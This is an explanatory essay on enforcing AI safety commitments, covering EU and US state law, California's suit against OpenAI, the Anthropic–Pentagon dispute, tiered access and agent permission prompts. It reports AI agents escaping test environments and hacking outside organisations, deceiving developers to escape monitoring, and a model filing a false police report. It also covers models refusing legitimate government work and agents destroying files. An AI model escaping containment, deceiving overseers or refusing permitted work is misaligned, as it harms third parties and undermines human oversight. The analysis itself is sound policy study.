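An evaluator can measure what a model can do by using it, but learns little about how the company trains or monitors it. Musk publicly supported the essay in which Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, so admitting some to xAI would be an easy way to show that he meant it. Google and Meta have a more pressing reason to admit them, because their models hacked outside organisations during tests, and an evaluator who sees only the finished model could miss the conditions that led to this.

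## Safety commitments backed by law

Anthropic and OpenAI can end their evaluators' access, and the leading developers have already weakened the promises to pause that only they could enforce. A law can stop developers from backing out in these ways if the government can detect a breach and the penalty is large enough to deter one. The European Union (EU) and three American states have passed laws that make some of the companies' voluntary practices mandatory. In November 2026, California also sued OpenAI under much older laws.

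### A voluntary code inside a binding law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever it is based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify how much testing or security is enough, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice drafted by independent experts.

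Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them. A signatory would gain little by leaving the code later, since the duties would remain.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models. It commits a developer to:

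- write a safety framework that says how much risk it will accept, and follow it;
- assess each model for at least four dangers, namely help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation;
- bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions;
- send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report justifying each release;
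- report serious incidents, within five days in the case of a serious cybersecurity breach.

Much of this repeats what companies promised in Seoul. Developers still choose their own thresholds, so their frameworks can be as vague as before, but a regulator now reads their reasoning and can ask for more detail.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He was partly right, because the code prescribes procedures that the Act leaves open. But Meta still had to comply with the Act, and it had to work out its own way to prove that it did.

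xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. Its signature was weak evidence of its practice, since it had released Grok 4 without a model card that same month.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish a breach. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. For models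 on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The Act also lets a company under investigation settle by offering to take specific safety measures. The Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies can avoid a formal finding that they broke the rules by offering to change their behaviour. Such a commitment would be much harder to withdraw than one in a company's own policy.

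The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had hacked outside organisations. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office considered the companies' earlier voluntary explanations insufficient, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*.

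Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings before the end of the year but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The case could depend on whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who partly agreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

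Under the lawyers' interpretation, the Act would not apply to the stage at which the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. The official's interpretation gives developers a reason to contain their models, but the Commission still could not act until containment had failed.

### When a fine changes the choice

As in the earlier two-company example, a penalty deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company had a turnover of €40 billion last year, so the Commission can fine it at most €1.2 billion. The legally required tests would delay its next model by eight weeks, and it would lose €100 million in profit each week, so skipping the tests would save it €800 million.

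If the company cares only about money and expects either the maximum fine or none, it will run the tests when

probability of the fine × €1,200 million > €800 million,

which means when it thinks the probability is above two-thirds. If it expects half the maximum, it will skip the tests even if it is certain to pay, because €600 million is less than €800 million. The length of the delay matters too. Twelve weeks would cost as much as the maximum fine, so the fine alone could not enforce a longer delay.

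The ceiling is never below €15 million, which makes the law harsher on small companies. The second column below assumes a turnover of €200 million and a delay that costs the same share of turnover as in the first column.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €40 billion | €200 million |
| 3% of turnover | €1.2 billion | €6 million |
| Maximum fine | €1.2 billion | €15 million |
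| Cost of an eight-week delay | €800 million | €4 million |
| Probability of the maximum fine at which testing pays | 67% | 27% |

The Commission can also restrict a model, which gives companies more reason to run the tests. If a quarter of the large company's profit from the model came from Europe, losing that market for 12 weeks would cost it another €300 million. That would bring the total penalty to €1.5 billion, and the company would run the tests if it put the chance of being penalized above 53%. Lawsuits and lost customers would lower that threshold further. But the Commission has never fined an AI developer under these powers, so companies have little basis for estimating the chance.

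### The American state laws

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on the developers of large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state enacted a less strict law, SB 53, in 2025. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law to regulate frontier developers.

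California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The developer must not punish employees who report serious dangers. California thus now requires the Seoul frameworks and model cards that companies used to publish voluntarily. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

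However, the developer still writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent the withdrawal.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, whereas developers now arrange outside assessments voluntarily.

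Fines of this size would hardly affect the large company in the example, which loses more than $1 million in two hours of delay. The reporting deadlines may matter more, because they make it an offence not to report on time. AI companies have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

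But the deadline helps only if the event qualifies as an incident under the law. Under SB 53, a loss of control qualifies if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring also qualifies if it shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report a similar attack would depend on how the state interpreted the rule about deception.

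### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters, this was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws in its heading, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, neither of which was written with AI in mind.

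The complaint accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

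OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

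A few days before Bonta, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations filed a broader suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The complaint's examples include an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

California's theory could make voluntary promises expensive to break. A company that falsely says it monitors every experiment may have misled its customers, even if no AI law required the monitoring. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Eighty violations would cost them $400,000 in total, while a million misled customers, each counted as a violation, would cost them $5 billion. The state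 also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and wants the court to order changes in how it tests models. For a company of OpenAI's size, that order could easily matter more than the penalties.

However, if courts punish companies for breaking specific promises, their lawyers will advise them to make vaguer ones. A document that lists "goals" exposes a company to much less risk than one that lists commitments. Laws such as SB 53 partly avoid this problem because they apply even to developers that promise nothing.

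The suit also shows how hard it is for a state to get information from an unwilling company. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information.

### Why some developers want a law

A company that already pays for safeguards has a lot to gain from a law that makes its competitors pay too. In the earlier example, where each adopter's care helps both companies, a law forcing the second company to adopt would raise the lone adopter's payoff from −1 to 2 and lower the other's from 3 to 2. The careful company therefore has a selfish reason to ask for the law and the careless one to oppose it, even though the law would raise their combined payoff from 2 to 4.

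Amodei has asked for stricter laws as his estimate of the danger has grown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had supported the three state laws because transparency was the best that legislators could sensibly require while the risks were unclear. He now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described this as going far beyond anything federal policymakers were seriously considering.

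The June plan dealt mainly with releases. By the end of November, after unreleased models had caused the summer's damage, Amodei also wanted companies to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally. He asked Congress to require embedded evaluators and to limit how fast AI improves itself. The law could cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or forbid them to train or release models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second option, with a government agency setting the levels, according to UA.News.

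OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, but its November proposal did not settle who would enforce them. It has also put more weight on helping society adapt. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) recounts that Altman and Pachocki once compared AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. The comparison also supports Amodei's case, because governments had to make carmakers fit the seat belts.

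### Whether the leaders would write the rules for themselves

The accusation of regulatory capture gained some support in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's senior lobbyists then publicly promised to revise it, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws. Critics had reason to be suspicious, because a company that wanted weak supervision would favor a mild federal law that overrode stricter state ones.

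Amodei's November proposals, however, suggest that his company is not mainly looking for protection. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from claims for damages.

The burden on newcomers depends on how legislators write the rules. A threshold based on computing power exempts a start-up that trains small models, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European fine makes less allowance for small companies, as the example of the small company shows, although the Commission can always impose less than the maximum. A better test of regulatory capture is whether a rule requires established companies to do anything they were not already doing. A requirement to publish a safety framework adds almost nothing to Anthropic's existing burden, while a required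 wait of 60 to 90 days would burden it far more than the 14 days it has chosen.

### What regulators know

Amodei takes seriously the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also raises the Collingridge dilemma, that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. For example, the AI Act's drafters concentrated on models that companies sell, but two years later the first serious incidents came from models that were not for sale.

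Governments can hire or borrow expertise. Bonta's office announced in 2025 that it would recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The Commission has a scientific panel that includes Yoshua Bengio, and a regulation in force since 10 August 2026 lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But most of the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that built it, which pays them more than any agency can.

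Amodei suggests that the government could license private organisations to do the testing and inspect those organisations itself. This would bring in more expertise, but it could repeat a problem from the chemical industry, where auditors certified companies' management systems but not their emissions. Licensed testers would have to examine the model itself, and the law would have to prevent companies from seeking out the most lenient tester.

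A government that can block a model can also play favourites, threatening a company that has displeased it or sparing one that has supported it, and more knowledge would not remove that danger. Amodei wants to limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against arbitrary decisions. These would probably include written reasons and an appeal to a court, both of which take time while the release is on hold.

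### Rivals abroad and opposition in Washington

European and state laws bind foreign companies that do business there, but not Chinese developers that sell their models only elsewhere. How much of their lead American companies would lose depends on the rule. If they are 6 to 12 months ahead of China, as Amodei estimates, a complete halt of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of a 6-month lead, or a sixth to a quarter of a 12-month lead. His proposed wait would use up less, since companies could still sell the new model. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident would hardly affect the lead. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against long compulsory delays but a weak one against most of the duties legislators have imposed so far.

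President Trump has made American dominance in AI a central aim and has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. If the Commission expects the United States to retaliate with tariffs, it may settle for a small fine or a negotiated promise. Developers that foresee this will think a serious penalty is less likely, which weakens deterrence.

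At home the administration has preferred voluntary measures such as the White House Accord. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He has since signed an executive order that Amodei welcomed as a small step towards a greater role for government, and members of Congress are debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. If a national law required those audits and left the states free to go further, it would extend to the whole country something close to what Illinois has planned for 2028. If it overrode the state laws and put little in their place, developers could drop duties they already carry out.

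## How customers respond to restricted models

A customer can make it very expensive for a developer to keep a restriction. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government cancelled its contract and tried to stop many other customers from dealing with the company. Most buyers who dislike a restriction have milder options, such as asking for an exemption or using another product.

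### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the company could not see the military's prompts or alter a model already in use.

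The limits did not worry the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that Claude was not safe for autonomous warfare because an error could kill soldiers or civilians, and that current law does not account for what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans.

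On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If he refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted.

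Anthropic's revised policy, which dropped its promise to pause, took effect on the day of that meeting. The company gave up one costly commitment and kept another in the same week. Its argument against acting alone could have applied to both, because Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. But a long pause would have threatened Anthropic's whole business, whereas the two limits ruled out a few uses by one customer. Keeping the limits put much less of its business at risk until the government made the consequences more severe.

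### What the refusal cost

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth said he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

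The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it could lose half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion would be at least 20 times the annual value of the cancelled agreement, which was at most $100 million.

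Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, and the full loss never occurred because Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders on 26 March. By November investors valued the company at more than $1 trillion. The threat could still influence other developers. Suppose a developer has a military contract worth $100 million a year and thinks that refusing a demand would certainly end the contract and carry a 10% risk of losing another $2 billion. Its expected loss from refusing is $300 million, three times the contract's annual value.

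### How other customers reacted

Federal agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove it. The speed of the removals suggests that many agencies could manage without Claude at short notice, but it isn't evidence of what they thought of Anthropic's limits, because they were following an order.

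Private customers had more choice. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic to express fear, confusion or doubt, and many defence contractors looked into ending their reliance on Claude. Expressing concern is much easier than leaving, and Lin describes only one departure in any detail. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

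These customers were worried about the government's reaction, so their behaviour is poor evidence that businesses dislike restricted models. A company that never planned to build autonomous weapons is unaffected when its supplier forbids them, but it may lose a great deal if using that supplier disqualifies it from government work.

An official who used Claude only to summarise documents could switch to another chatbot, but leaving was harder for companies that had built Claude into their own products. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their defence contracts.

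Some government users soon wanted Anthropic's technology again. In April the company announced it was deploying its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using it around the same time. The government apparently needed a more capable model enough to use one from a supplier it objected to.

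### What OpenAI agreed to instead

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company will not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to accept without its two exceptions.

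| Term | Anthropic's earlier arrangement | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Enforcement | The contract only | The contract, OpenAI's own safety software and its security-cleared staff |
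| Access after deployment | None for Anthropic | OpenAI runs the safety software and can update it |

On paper, OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's limit because it applies only where existing rules require human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the clause might cover fewer cases. OpenAI says this could not happen because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The contract cites a directive by its date, but the weapons clause refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy".

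OpenAI relies more on technical protection. Its models run only in the cloud, and it says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device. Cloud-only access rules out use in a drone that has to operate without a connection. But a model in the cloud might still be able to direct a weapon that stays connected, so the software and staff would still have to notice and prevent such use.

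On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened the surveillance terms by adding the ban on intentional domestic surveillance. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Anthropic's public refusal may have contributed to this change, though OpenAI says only that it wanted to make its principles clear.

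In an internal memo that later leaked, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. Anthropic's limits prohibited more than OpenAI's, but his criticism overlooks that Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to obey them. OpenAI is more likely to notice a breach, and it says it could then terminate the contract.

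OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the supply chain designation and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI out of classified military work, because OpenAI took over the business. But OpenAI also insisted on some restrictions, so Anthropic was somewhat less isolated than Hegseth had suggested.

### The government's argument

A military has to know in advance what its equipment will do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. In an emergency, even a few minutes' delay could lead to deaths. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation,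 but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company did not object to that use.

The government also argued that Anthropic might build its moral views into Claude without telling anyone. Lawfare summarises this as a concern that undisclosed guardrails could endanger soldiers and civilians. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He writes that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

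Another objection to restricted models is that they could let a private company overrule elected representatives. Suppose Congress authorised an automatic defence against drones that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. If the army depended on a model whose developer forbade this, the army could not use the defence until it replaced the model.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons to stop a boot manufacturer from using Claude for its accounting. Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to switch, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

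### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the designation in two courts. Congress wrote both laws to protect government systems from sabotage and similar interference. According to Anthropic, when Congress passed the second law in 2018, the examples before it were a Russian software company and two Chinese telecommunications companies.

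On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after deployment, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, but Lin found that this distrust arose mainly from the company's public statements. She also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying "I think we are very close here". Michael would hardly have been so eager to sign a contract if he had feared sabotage.

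The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

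Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, saying the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

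The majority is right that a refusal at a critical moment does the same damage whatever the developer intended. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but testers can find only the refusals they provoke. However, nearly every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI openly runs safety software that it can update. If the power to build in a refusal is enough to justify a designation, the government could designate almost any of these developers after a contract dispute.

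The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but does not bar other agencies from using it. Contractors still have to work out which uses are barred. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that in Lin's court, government lawyers said a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. In the Washington case, however, they said contractors could not use Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts.

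Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Claude face legal risk and disruption. A cautious contractor might drop Claude altogether, because that is simpler than proving which employees used it for which contract. The designation could therefore drive away customers whom the law allows Anthropic to keep.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

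### Different limits for different users

A restriction costs a developer less if the developer can exempt customers who have a good reason. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

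A security engineer may need to write an attack to test whether her company's systems can withstand it, but her request can look just like a criminal's. Some developers address this problem with *tiered access*, giving most users a restricted model and vetted users a less restricted one. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, while vetted users can get more help. Similarly, Claude Gov handles classified documents that the commercial version may refuse.

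Suppose 10,000 people want such help, of whom 9,900 are defenders and 100 are attackers. If the developer refuses everyone, it stops all the attackers but also turns away all the defenders. If everyone applies for vetting, and the developer approves 80% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, it helps 7,920 defenders and 5 attackers.

| Policy | Defenders helped | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
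| No restriction | 9,900 | 100 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Vetting, and everyone applies | 7,920 | 5 |
| Vetting, and only half the defenders apply | 3,960 | 5 |

The last row could easily be the most realistic. A bank with a large security team will fill in the forms, but a volunteer who maintains free software may not bother, even though many companies may depend on it. Vetting also becomes less safe as more users gain approval, because a criminal can steal an approved account. Five attackers could still do more harm than the other 95 if those five were the most skilled.

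Wrongful refusals can also harm a developer even after it has corrected them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court counted past refusals of government tasks against Anthropic even though the company had since resolved the problems. A developer that expects this will probably test an exemption with a customer before the customer depends on the model.

### Who can leave and who wants the restriction

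Consumers can usually switch chatbots in minutes, which limits what one company's restriction can achieve. In November 2025 Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. A teenager who wanted to continue could try giving a false age or go to a competitor. If 100 teenagers stopped using the service and 60 moved to a less careful one, the restriction would have protected at most 40. A fall in Character.AI's teenage use would therefore overstate the benefit.

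Switching can be harder when people have grown attached to a model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, which many users liked for its warmth. After they protested, OpenAI restored the model that month, but later retired it. OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o simply as a safety measure, but a safety restriction that changed a chatbot's personality could meet the same resistance. Switching to GPT-5 required little money or effort from these users. Their loss was relational, the kind that Blut and colleagues found most closely associated with customers staying with a supplier.

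Protests don't reliably predict what customers will do. Thousands of angry messages can come from a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Some people who threaten to cancel will stay, and other customers will leave without complaining. To measure how many subscribers leave because of a restriction, a company could introduce it for a randomly chosen group and compare their cancellations with everyone else's. It could then ask those who left whether the restriction was the reason.

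Large organisations that have built a model into their work find it harder to switch, but they also have more bargaining power. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude, which gave it a reason to threaten Anthropic instead of going elsewhere. A small business that was equally dependent on Claude would probably have had to accept the limits.

The people who benefit most from a restriction often don't pay for the model. Americans who don't want the military to use AI to monitor them have no say in a defence contract, and a parent may welcome an age limit that a teenager resents. Developers will probably find it easier to keep a restriction when the buyer also benefits. A hospital, for example, might pay more for an assistant that refuses to recommend a dose without the patient's weight, because the hospital would be liable for a mistake.

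## How users handle human approval of AI agents

Anyone who uses an AI agent can require it to ask before it acts. A single programmer or a whole company can adopt this safety commitment without buying anything, but each request takes a few seconds to answer. A user can usually abandon the commitment just by changing a setting. Most of the evidence about whether people keep it comes from programmers, because they were the first to use agents on a large scale.

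### How a permission prompt works

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test is failing and fix it. The agent reads the relevant files, usually without needing permission because reading changes nothing. When it then tries to edit a file or run a command, such as one that installs a missing component, the software around the agent stops it and displays a *permission prompt*, which asks the user to approve the action. The user can approve it once, approve all actions of that kind from then on, or refuse. If the user approves, the agent acts, reads the result and chooses its next step, which may trigger another prompt. If the user refuses, the agent looks for another way or asks what to do.

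Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running each command or changing a file. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic calls this a safe default but concedes that users could not start a large task and walk away. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee said the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

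Even a user who reads every approval prompt may not know what they are approving, because the prompt shows a command and not its effects. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a set-up script also approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved an uninformative prompt (a few reports involved both). The reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, because people rarely report a command they refused.

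### What the usage data show

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. As with the near-perfect checklist compliance that Ontario's hospitals reported, we can tell little from these rates about how much attention people pay. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands if one in 200 were harmful.

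Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They evidently read the plans. The gap doesn't prove that they ignore the commands, though, because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

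Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience, using data on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.)

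Experience may not fully explain the rise in automatic approval. The analysis covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning.

### Whether users stop paying attention or supervise differently

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder saw a smaller change, writing in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

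Surveys suggest that many people watch their agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents.

Users mostly intervene to keep the agent on task. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In Anthropic's data, too, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Watching the agent works well for catching these mistakes, because a programmer who notices after five minutes that it is rewriting the wrong file has lost only five minutes.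 It works badly for destructive commands, because the agent can delete a database in a second, before the programmer has time to react.

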